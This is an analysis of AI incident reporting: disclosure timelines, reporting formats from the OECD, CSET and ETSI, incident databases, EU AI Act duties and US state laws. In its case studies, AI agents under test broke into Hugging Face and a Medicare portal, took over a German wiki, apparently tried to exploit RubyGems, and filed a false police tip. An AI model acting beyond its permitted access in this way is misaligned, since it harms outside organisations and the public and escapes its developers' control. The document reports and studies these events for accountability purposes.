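The table gives the main dates for cases other than the Hugging Face breach. For the two tests run by outside organisations, the developer appears in the notice column because it also needed to know what its models had done.

| Case | Event | Detection | Notice | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German wiki | May and June | Outside researchers: late August; OpenAI: date undisclosed | To the wiki: date unclear | 4 September, by researchers; 5 September, by OpenAI |
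| Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | To Services Australia: 10 September | 24 September, by the Australian government |
| AISI's tests | From 25 July | 28 July | To OpenAI: 3 August | 4 August |
| Irregular's tests | Date unclear | By 29 July | To OpenAI: 29 July; to others affected: date unclear | 4 August |
| Anthropic: US visa forms | May and August | Date unclear | Date unclear | October |
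| Anthropic: false police tip | July | Date unclear | To the police: about two months after the event | October |

AISI detected its incident within three days, while OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find the Medicare breach. The comparison is a little unfair, since AISI was watching one set of tests and OpenAI was searching billions of old runs. OpenAI then took at least another 29 days to tell Services Australia, a delay that the size of the search does not explain.

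Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the Medicare breach on 24 September, Australian time. He said the agent was not believed to have accessed personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026) reports that Albanese called the breach unacceptable and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure. OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model reached individual patient or client records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). That finding is reassuring about the damage but doesn't address the complaint about the delay.

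Anthropic faced a similar complaint. On 9 October it reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In July one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal, and the false tip was marked as spam. But a company cannot be sure that a false tip did no harm until it asks the police what they did with it.

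The German wiki incident drew harsher criticism, because critics objected to silence as well as delay. Nolan reports that unnamed OpenAI employees accused executives of pressing them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but the employees had accused executives. Congressman Pat Ryan said that after the Hugging Face breach he and a colleague, Greg Casar, had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer. The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki, but would not give the date.

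OpenAI replied that the wiki incident was an example of misalignment, meaning that an AI system had failed to follow human intentions, and that it resembled cases the company had already disclosed. It also argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such events. Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its own incident reporting needs to improve. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that the company called it "past time" to define standards and promised to publish its own framework.

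OpenAI has a point about public disclosure. The EU code of practice it signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and agents filling a dormant wiki with messages do not fit neatly into either category. But a company doesn't need an industry standard to tell a website's owner that the company's agents have been writing there. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that a voluntary framework has limits and that lawmakers should extend existing laws so that the public learns of the next such incident, whichever company causes it.

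## What a report contains and what public databases record

OpenAI reported the Medicare breach to Services Australia in its own words rather than on a standard form, which would have had fields for the harm that occurred and how the AI system was involved. Several organisations have designed such forms since the start of 2025, but most public records of AI incidents still come from news articles, which rarely contain all the information a form would collect.

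### Three report formats

The OECD published its common framework in February 2025. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, collected 88 possible criteria from four existing schemes, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's portal for product recalls. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three of the schemes and added 19 others. Seven of the resulting 29 criteria are mandatory:

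- a title
- a description of the incident
- how the AI system is related to it
- who is submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity
- type of harm

The other 22 criteria are optional, including the date, the country, the name and version of the system, and the organisation that developed or deployed it. The framework lets anyone submit a report, including people who don't have these details. Someone whose loan application was rejected by an algorithm, for example, may not know who made it. But two valid reports of the same event might then have no date or product name in common to show that they match. Authorities that adopt the framework can make more of the criteria mandatory.

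CSET's list, from January 2025, is for a system in which companies would have to report incidents. It appears in *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), which draws on twelve databases and documents about AI harms, and on reporting in transport, healthcare and computer security. The list includes technical documents that only a company is likely to have, such as a "model card", which describes a model's intended use and test data, and a datasheet on its training data. It also includes the safeguards in place before the incident, which the OECD's list omits. This information is useful because a safeguard that failed needs a different remedy from one that was never installed. Members of the public would fill in a shorter form.

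In March 2026, ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and computing, turned the OECD's list into a machine-readable format called the AI Common Incident Expression. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) defines a record with the OECD's 29 criteria and a compulsory field for the format's version, which brings the number of required fields to eight. Many fields have a fixed list of answers, so a program can sort records from different countries without a person reading each one.

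| | OECD | CSET | ETSI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | Date of first known occurrence (optional) | Start and end dates, and how long the harm lasted | Same as the OECD |
| System identity | Name, version, developer and deployer (all optional) | Model card, system card, datasheet, and details of the provider, operator and deployer | Same as the OECD |
| Cause | The AI system's relation to the event (mandatory); links to the model or training data (optional) | Technical factors and other factors, recorded separately | Same as the OECD |
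| Severity | One scale, from hazard to disaster (mandatory) | Seven factors, with no overall scale | The OECD's scale without "disaster" (required) |

None of the three has a separate field for when somebody detected the incident or when they told the people affected. The fields in a completed form for the Medicare breach would therefore not show how long OpenAI waited before notifying Services Australia.

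The OECD's options for cause are also rather coarse. One option, "overreliance and intentional misuse", covers both a doctor who trusts a model too much and a person who uses one to commit fraud. Dixon and Frase separate technical factors from human and organisational ones, partly to distinguish intentional harm from accidents.

The OECD's severity scale is easy to use but leaves a lot to the reporter's judgement. Its highest level, disaster, is for events that disrupt a whole community and may exceed its ability to cope. CSET's seven factors describe the harm more fully. They cover how acute it was, how long it lasted, how often it occurred, how many people were exposed, whether it fell disproportionately on one group, whether it can be put right, and whether people could challenge or opt out of the system's output. But Dixon and Frase do not say how to combine these factors into a score,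 so a regulator could not rely on them to decide which of two incidents to deal with first.

ETSI's severity list contains "incident" twice and omits "disaster", which looks like a mistake in copying the OECD's scale. A reporter could type "disaster" into the free-text option, but a program that sorts reports by the fixed options might miss it. The printed code for the format also lacks several commas, so software would reject it until somebody added them.

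A more widely used standard may come from ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, which are developing ISO/IEC 25870 at the OECD's request. *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, an undated presentation by Garris, describes a working draft with 36 data elements and a target date of October 2027. The draft is meant to stay compatible with the OECD's framework. Although it is described as a standard for "harm-related incidents", it also covers near misses, because its definition includes events that can result in harm. It does not address who must report, when, or to whom.

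### How ETSI records pass between organisations

In ETSI's system, organisations keep their own records instead of using a central database, and they publish directories showing where to find those records. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) sets out what each directory entry contains.

Collections of reports can be listed in directories that copy entries from one another. The design follows Global CVE, a decentralised system for identifying software vulnerabilities. For example, a transport regulator with a collection of reports on self-driving cars could publish an entry with the collection's name, address and contact details, and any limits on access. A university could copy the entry into its own directory, and a researcher there could follow the address to the regulator's reports. A directory can also list other directories, so entries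 can spread from server to server and stay up to date without anyone managing the whole network.

An entry can say "Members only", so a group of companies could reveal that it has a collection of incident reports without opening it to the public. This might persuade some companies to take part, but outsiders would learn little beyond the collection's existence.

Duplicate records are the bigger problem. The first part of ETSI's specification defines a unique identifier for each incident, but the record in the second part has no field for it. If a hospital and its supplier both reported the same patient's death, somebody would have to notice that the two records matched. Adding a field would be easy, but the organisations would still have to agree on who assigns the identifier.

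The system was also unfinished when ETSI published it. The address of ETSI's own repository was marked "TBD", and the series is due to include a third part on security incidents.

### A sample report on the first day

Suppose a clinic uses an AI agent to book and move appointments. On Friday night the agent cancels 140 of them, and a receptionist notices on Monday morning. One patient missed a Saturday check for a blood-thinning drug and is now in hospital with bleeding. The clinic's manager fills in a report that day. The table shows the seven mandatory OECD fields and some of the optional ones.

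| Field | Entry on the first day | Mandatory? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Title | AI agent cancelled 140 clinic appointments | Yes |
| Description | Agent cancelled appointments on Friday night. Staff noticed on Monday. A patient who missed a check is in hospital. | Yes |
| AI system's relation to the incident | Direct cause of the cancellations. Link to the patient's bleeding: unknown | Yes |
| Submitter | Clinic manager, a user of the system | Yes |
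| Supporting material | Appointment records. The supplier has not yet sent its logs. | Yes |
| Severity | Hazard, for now | Yes |
| Harm type | Physical, if the missed check contributed to the bleeding | Yes |
| Date of first known occurrence | Friday. Earlier cancellations: unknown | No |
| System name and version | The supplier's appointments agent. Version: unknown | No |
| Developer and deployer | The supplier and the clinic. Maker of the underlying model: unknown | No |
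| Amount of harm | 140 cancellations. Number of patients harmed: unknown | No |
| Link to the model or training data | Unknown | No |
| Action taken | Staff switched off the agent and are telephoning patients | No |
| Steps to reproduce the incident | Unknown | No |

Severity is the hardest field to fill in, because the manager has to choose an answer before the doctors know why the patient is bleeding. The scale has an "other" option but no "unknown" option. If the missed check is later found to have caused serious harm, the event was a serious incident from the start.

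The manager will therefore need to correct the report, but neither the OECD's list nor ETSI's record has a field for the report's date or revision number. ETSI's record has a version number, but it refers to the version of the format. If a database received both the first report and the correction, its operators might not be able to tell which was newer unless the manager said so in the description.

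The manager could also complete every mandatory field without naming the product. Such a report would show that something went wrong at one clinic, but other clinics would need the product's name and version to find out whether they were at risk.

### Extra fields for AI agents

The sample report says what the agent did but gives little help in working out why. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to propose 17 further items for security incidents involving agents. Several come in pairs, one for what the agent was able to do and one for what it actually did. At the clinic, these items would raise the following questions:

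- Permissions: Did the agent use its own account or a receptionist's, and who or what gave it the task? How much could it do without approval, and did anyone approve the cancellations?
- Memory: What stored information did the agent read or change? It might have saved a false note weeks earlier that the clinic would be closed.
- Tools: Which programs could it use, which did it use on Friday night, what instructions did it send them and what did they return?
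- Connected agents: Which other agents was it meant to work with, which took part and what messages did they exchange?

The question about connected agents matters because an incident can happen even when every agent works as designed. Suppose a staffing agent correctly reports that one doctor is away, and the appointments agent takes this to mean the whole clinic is closed. A report that covered only the appointments agent would leave out the staffing agent's part in the error.

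The OECD's list has a field for the agent's maximum level of autonomy and another for incidents linked to several AI systems. Neither would record whether the agent used all the autonomy it had. If it could cancel appointments without approval but normally asked first, investigators would want to know why it didn't ask on Friday.

This information could cause harm if it leaked. The messages would contain patients' names, and the list includes authentication tokens, which work like passwords. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore distinguish the evidence a company keeps from the part it discloses. They also warn that an attacker might cause an incident so that the report would reveal a competitor's secrets. They do not settle which items should be mandatory.

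If someone had deliberately tricked the clinic's agent, a security team would need still more information. *When it comes to AI incidents*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that the OECD's framework leaves out what defenders need to know about an attack. It gives the example of people who alter their faces so that a security camera can't detect them. The right response depends on how easy the trick is, how many people know it and whether other cameras share the same components. If few people know it, it may be safer to keep the details private until the manufacturer has a fix.

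### How the public databases collect and classify entries

Anyone can submit a news article to the AI Incident Database through a web form, and editors review it before adding it. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) uses a copy of the database downloaded on 10 March 2025, which contained 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, with between one and 58 reports per incident.

A few people collect most of the reports. Most submitters have sent only one, while a handful have sent hundreds, and the most active are current or former editors. One of them told Richards and colleagues that they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing interesting or they ran out of time. The number of reports attached to an incident is therefore a poor measure of how much attention it received. The database uses several taxonomies of causes and harms, but Sidhu and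 colleagues found that editors had not applied any of them to every incident.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) follows news outlets in real time. As of early 2025, it chose outlets partly by their web traffic. Its entries can include the type of harm, the industry, the people affected and a short explanation of why the event counts as an AI incident. Perset and colleagues note that its severity labels, which include hazard, injury and death, mostly concern physical harm. A wrongful arrest or a large financial loss fits this scale poorly. The OECD planned to let the public submit incidents too, which would test the 29 criteria in practice.

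AIAAIC also takes submissions from the public and reviews them before publishing them. Like the AI Incident Database, it relies mainly on news and trade media, and it had hundreds of incidents when Richards and colleagues wrote. It also covers controversies, so it can include disputes over AI systems as well as distinct harmful events.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies incidents from the AI Incident Database using MIT's taxonomies of causes and risks. The tracker cannot independently confirm trends in the database, because any event missing from the database is also missing from the tracker.

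Incident totals vary widely with the method of collection. *AI incident reporting*, a policy paper by Shaffer Shane for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, cites more than 10,000 AI safety incidents recorded by news outlets since 2014. That is over ten times the AI Incident Database's total in March 2025. Neither figure is an estimate of how many incidents happened.

### Why a rising count is not a rising rate

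A running total such as the AI Incident Database's normally only goes up, and editors can add old events at any time. Even a count of new incidents per year could rise while AI became safer, as this invented example shows.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations with chatbots | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Conversations that cause harm | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Share of harmful conversations covered by the news | 5% | 10% |
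| Incidents in the database | 50 | 150 |
| Harmful conversations per million | 1 | 0.5 |

The number of incidents in the database triples, although the risk per conversation halves. Part of the increase is real, since 500 more conversations caused harm, and the rest comes from better news coverage. The database's count measures neither the total harm, which is needed to decide how many people need help, nor the rate of harm per conversation, which is needed to judge whether chatbots have become safer to use.

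The bias can also be in the opposite direction. Journalists tend to cover surprising or controversial events, so they may lose interest in a type of failure as it becomes common. If the news had covered only 2% of harmful conversations in the second year, the database would have recorded 30 incidents, a fall of 40%, even though the amount of harm rose by half.

Richards and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database consists almost exclusively of English-language media reports, so a harmful welfare algorithm in Brazil is less likely to appear in it than a similar one in Britain, unless the English-language press picks up the story. A chart of incidents by country would partly show where English-speaking journalists work. Harms that nobody has investigated or clearly described are also likely to be missing, whatever the language.

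Duplicates can raise the count further. The OECD, for example, has separate entries for the Hugging Face breach. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* proposes software that matches reports to incidents. The software was better at finding the right incident when it compared full descriptions as well as headlines, which raised its scores on ranking measures by an average of 15 to 25 percentage points. But it only suggests matches for an editor to check, and it cannot find an incident that nobody submitted.

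To estimate the rate of AI incidents, researchers would need to know how much people use AI, just as they need to know how far people drive to calculate a crash rate. They would also need a count of incidents that does not depend on news coverage, such as one from a survey of hospitals that use a particular product.

### What studies of the databases have found

The founders of the AI Incident Database hoped that developers would learn from one another's failures, as people in aviation do. News reports seldom contain enough technical detail for them to do so. Dixon and Frase found that the databases usually recorded the names of the system and its deployer but contained much less information about the model's properties, test results or training data.

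Better evidence can support a more detailed analysis. Richards and colleagues describe how Carl Macrae used reports from official crash investigators, as well as news stories, to identify 24 sources of risk behind the first pedestrian death involving an autonomous vehicle. Most incidents in the database have no official investigation.

The databases have been more useful for showing which kinds of harm come to public attention. Richards and colleagues found that 39% of the recorded incidents harmed people going about ordinary civic life, such as walking down a street or visiting a hospital, and 35% harmed users of the system, though these groups overlap. In almost 45% of incidents, the same organisation had developed and deployed the AI. In 9.4%, both the developer and the deployer were unknown, and 80% of those cases involved deepfakes.

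Richards and colleagues also studied who responds after harm. Since 2023 the database's editors have marked reports that contain an official response from a developer or deployer. They had marked 163 reports, covering 48 incidents, but only five met the database's definition of a response. Microsoft, for example, published a blog post after its chatbot Tay wrote racist messages. The five responses acknowledged the problem and expressed an intention to improve, but did not explain in useful detail what had gone wrong. None appeared to have come to the database directly from a company.

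Most of the other marked reports contained company statements to journalists or reactions from victims, parents and lawmakers. After fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school, parents organised meetings, police investigated and the state committed to drafting a new law. The database has 21 "responses" to this incident, although the study lists the AI system's developer and deployer as unknown.

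This affects how to interpret the study's main finding, that a response is no more likely when there is an identifiable company to hold responsible. Incidents with the same developer and deployer made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents marked as having a response. Incidents where neither was known made up 9.4% of the database and 29% of those with a response. Since an unknown developer cannot issue a statement, the second comparison must mostly reflect other people's reactions. It is good evidence that anonymous deepfakes provoke public demands for action, but weak evidence about whether known companies take responsibility for the harm they cause.

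The study offers more tentative evidence that a company's response depends on who was harmed. Microsoft responded to the Tay incident with a blog post, but when another of its systems harmed an organisation, it opened an official inquiry within a month. Richards and colleagues suggest that organisations have more power than individual users to demand a response. That is plausible, but the two incidents differed in other ways and both involved the same company.

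They also found surprisingly few responses when governments used AI on the public. The only one they identified came from Detroit's police, who changed their facial recognition rules after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. Other authorities may have responded without anyone submitting an article about it to the database.

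## Reporting duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, with reports going mainly to national authorities. Article 55(1)(c) applies to the most capable general-purpose models, with reports going to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises those models. The Act requires only that Article 55 reports arrive "without undue delay". The deadlines in the right-hand column below come from a voluntary code of practice.

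| | High-risk systems (Article 73) | General-purpose models with systemic risk (Article 55 and the code) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement of EU law | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |
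| Start of the duty | In practice, December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |

### High-risk systems

Many high-risk systems are stand-alone products used in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Others are built into goods that EU safety law already covers, such as machinery.

The provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in each member state where the incident occurred. If the provider does not know where it occurred, the European Commission's draft guidance uses the deployer's business location instead. The current version of the EU AI Act also lists the AI Office as a possible recipient. Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the authorities.

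The deadlines in Article 73 are outer limits. The provider must report immediately, and can send an incomplete report if it does not yet have all the facts.

If an Irish company's recruitment software rejects large numbers of applicants in France because of their ethnicity, the company has up to 15 days to tell the French authority. If the software is doing the same thing in Germany and Spain, this is probably a "widespread infringement", because the same unlawful practice is harming a shared interest in at least three member states at once. The company would then have two days to notify the authorities in all three countries.

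### The Commission's draft guidance

The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 with a reporting template and took comments until 7 November 2025, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*. Under the draft, a malfunction counts as a cause if the harm probably would not have happened in the same form without it, even when a person made the final decision. For example, a doctor might give the wrong treatment after relying on a faulty analysis of a scan, or an employer might consider only the candidates that biased software has passed. A provider therefore can't avoid reporting just because a human was supposed to check the output.

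The draft is much narrower on fundamental rights, where it would limit reports to significant, large-scale breaches. The Commission says that authorities would otherwise receive reports that required no action. This limit is hard to reconcile with one of the draft's own examples of indirect causation, in which a person is refused a loan because a credit scoring system wrongly marked them as unreliable. That refusal alone would not meet the large-scale test. Discrimination also tends to be discovered through individual complaints, so a provider could receive several before anyone recognised a pattern that it had to report.

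Under this part of the AI Act, disruption of critical infrastructure counts as a serious incident only if it is irreversible as well as serious. If an AI system causes a day-long power cut and engineers then restore the supply, the operator may have to report it within 24 hours under the NIS2 cybersecurity directive, but it would probably not meet the AI Act's test. If the system destroys patient records that nobody can reconstruct, both laws could apply. A provider that can't yet tell whether the damage is permanent should send an initial report within the two-day deadline.

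The draft's test for property damage is whether it leaves the item unfit for its intended use. The draft also sets a minimum loss of 5% of the purchase price, so the loss must be much larger for a factory than for a cheap device.

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. The draft's examples of such alterations include software updates, overwritten training data and modified log files. The provider can still patch a dangerous fault at once, since it has to inform the authority but does not need to wait for permission.

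Some industries, such as medical devices and finance, will send few reports under Article 73 because they already report under other laws. Mondaq's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that financial firms, which must report major technology failures under a separate regulation, would have to file an additional report under the AI Act only when fundamental rights are involved.

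### The postponement

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 24 July, the EU published a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

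National authorities will probably receive few reports under Article 73 before December 2027. The reporting duty falls only on providers of high-risk systems, and it would be odd to enforce it before the main rules for those systems apply. A lawyer could still argue that the duty took effect on the original date, because Article 73 is in Chapter IX of the Act, while White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the postponed rules as most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III.

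### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk" to track, document and report serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures. These models have capabilities at or near the level of the most advanced models, and their failures could spread widely enough to affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

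The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out a procedure for following this short instruction. Signing the code is voluntary, and OpenAI has signed it. CSET explains that regulators treat adherence to the code as a sign of compliance with the Act, so signatories have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways.

A signatory's initial report covers seven points:

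- when the incident started and ended
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the available evidence of the model's role
- what the company has done or plans to do
- what it recommends that the authorities do

If the company doesn't know something, it records that in the report. It must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report adds an analysis of the root cause, including any safeguards that failed, and any related patterns the company has found, such as data on near misses. The company therefore reports near misses to the AI Office only as background to a serious incident. It must keep its records for at least five years.

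The deadlines run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, which can be much later than the incident. If OpenAI became aware on 20 July 2026, when it told Hugging Face that its models were probably responsible, the five-day limit for a cybersecurity breach would have ended on 25 July, and the first update would have been due by 22 August.

This starting point could reward a company for not looking hard for incidents. The code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easier for users and other companies to report incidents to them.

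The 60-day limit has a similar weakness, because it starts only when the incident is resolved. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken steps to repair the harm, where possible, and to reduce the wider risk. A company that is slow to take these steps therefore gets longer to explain the root cause. The updates reduce this problem, because they must include new information as it becomes available.

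The code also does nothing directly for victims, since reports go to authorities. It is unclear whether the EU duty extended to the Medicare breach in Australia. Even if it did, the Australian government would have learned nothing from a report made on time to the AI Office unless the office passed it on.

On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a template for serious incident reports that follows the fields in the code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* reports that the template has no clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which is odd because the system relies on reports submitted in stages.

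The Commission also states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Similarly, as act legal points out, notifying a breach under EU data protection law does not automatically lead to a penalty. This protection is much weaker than what American pilots get when they report a mistake to NASA. The AI Office can still investigate a company that reports an incident, and fine it for any violation found.

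### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI notified the EU of the breach, but this does not show that it had to, since a cautious company might report an event that the law does not cover. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The European think tank cep doubts that any clear duty applied. It is unclear both whether the breach was a "serious incident" and whether the Act covers models that a company is still testing.

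A serious incident must lead to one of four kinds of harm, and a cybersecurity breach is not one of them. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and its service suffered no known irreversible disruption. The closest matches are harm to property, if stolen code and credentials count, and a breach of data protection obligations, which exist to protect a fundamental right. Neither clearly fits, because Hugging Face still had its code and could replace its credentials, and the agents opened very little customer content.

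The argument for a duty relies more on the code, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches and explicitly includes cyberattacks. That deadline would make little sense if such breaches were not serious incidents. The Commission evidently accepts that they are, since it considers the code an adequate way to comply with the Act. But its view does not bind a court, and under the code's glossary the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation. OpenAI could have argued that the deadline applies only to breaches that also cause one of the four harms. That argument would have been legally respectable but awkward for OpenAI to make, because it had signed the code.

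The dispute over testing is harder to settle. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service. cep argues that this exemption covers the July test, an internal evaluation of an unreleased model, and that Article 55 applies only to models already on the market.

However, OpenAI was testing two models. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already been released in Europe, so its provider already had a duty to report serious incidents. This duty probably applies even if OpenAI was testing a version that had some safeguards switched off and that customers could not buy. For the purposes of assessing and reducing systemic risk, the code generally treats versions of a model with few or no safeguards as the same model, and it requires companies to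 report incidents "along the entire model lifecycle".

The case for a reporting duty is therefore reasonably strong for GPT-5.6 Sol. It is much weaker for the internal research model, which OpenAI said was chiefly responsible for the breach, according to The Next Web. If that model had acted alone, the duty would depend on a generous interpretation of the law.

Article 2(8) offers one such interpretation, because its exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI meant to run a closed test, but its agents reached Hugging Face's live servers. The exemption applies if the test is judged by the developer's intention, but not if it is judged by its actual effects, because on that view it became a real-world test when the agents reached those servers. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), a second-hand account, reports that Commission officials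 take the second view.

The Commission also told MLex (2026) that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this "is not enough for legal certainty" and that the Act would need updating if the exemption proved too broad. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, argued that the exemption cannot create "a regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent is operating in the real world.

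Lagodinsky is right about the uncertainty, because a company has five days to decide whether to report a breach and can't plan around an interpretation that the Commission will settle afterwards. The effects-based view seems closer to the purpose of the exemption, which is to let companies experiment without having every experiment regulated, since Hugging Face had not agreed to be part of an experiment. But a court could reasonably hold that it must follow the wording of Article 2(8) and that lawmakers have to fix any problem with it.

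### What OpenAI reported and what it did not

OpenAI also filed a report on the German wiki that its agents took over in May and June. According to Euronews, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed on 7 September that the Commission had received it. He warned that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and said companies have to be precise about the measures they plan to take.

The Next Web notes that nobody has explained which obligation the report falls under, and the takeover doesn't fit neatly under any of the code's deadlines. The Commission will not disclose the filing date, so outsiders can't judge whether the report met the "without undue delay" standard.

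OpenAI did not file a formal report on a third event, involving RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. On 11 September independent security researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered vulnerability. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claims about exploitation. A week later a Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company, but had received no incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

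Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" rather narrowly. The article says OpenAI did not report the wiki takeover, but the Commission had confirmed receiving a report of it eleven days earlier. OpenAI's threshold for reporting is therefore lower than the article implies, at least for events that are already public.

OpenAI's decision on RubyGems may also have been lawful. If OpenAI's account is correct, nothing serious happened. If the researchers are right, there was an attempted attack with no established harm, which the code would treat as a near miss. A regulator would still want to know about an attempt to break into a software registry, because many programs depend on the packages it distributes. The AI Office learned of this case because outsiders published it.

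### Enforcement by the AI Office

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, after the breach but before the wiki and RubyGems cases became public. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As The Next Web notes, it can do so not only for breaking the main rules but also for supplying incomplete information or refusing corrective measures.

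Lawyers and campaigners disagree about whether the AI Office can remove a model from the EU market. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer and member of Ireland's AI Advisory Council, told MLex that the Office cannot restrict a model's availability in the EU and can do no more than impose fines. An open letter from The Future Society and other groups, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), lists removal from the market among the available measures. Article 93 of the Act supports the letter, since it lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Scannell is more convincing on the practical point that a model is hard to keep out of Europe if people can still reach it over the internet.

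In August the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, covering safety, security and how they train their models. MLex describes this as the first regulatory move under the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic had also voluntarily handed over documents about their own incidents. Anthropic had disclosed that a Claude model under test gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office judged the two companies' documents insufficient. By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from both companies, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

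According to Uuk's summary of reporting from November, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission still lacked these basic facts several months after the breaches. The initial reports under the code should supply some of them for each incident, but a regulator cannot work out the total from these reports if a company decides that some of its incidents are not reportable.

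On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission responded that it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December the Commission had announced no formal case.

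A formal case might rest on duties other than reporting. Article 55 also requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks and to keep their models secure, and Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That approach would suit the Commission because it would not have to prove that a breach without deaths, injuries or lasting disruption was a serious incident. The Commission would still have to overcome the research exemption, and a win on those grounds would not clarify which breaches companies must report.

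## Reporting duties in the United States and other countries

OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach, but it had no clear duty to tell the US government or its home state of California. The United States has no general federal law on reporting AI incidents. The most specific duties come from three state laws on highly capable models, two of which don't take effect until 2027.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What companies must do, or would have to do |
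| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Report essentially the same incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Report essentially the same incidents within 72 hours |
| Federal securities rules | In force | Public companies disclose cybersecurity incidents that are material to investors within four business days |
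| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary | Signatories apply four layers of controls and audits |
| Federal task force's disclosure demand | Announced in October, with a reporting process to follow | Disclose incidents involving their models immediately |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | Report a short list of grave events that occur outside structured testing |

### How reporting works in California

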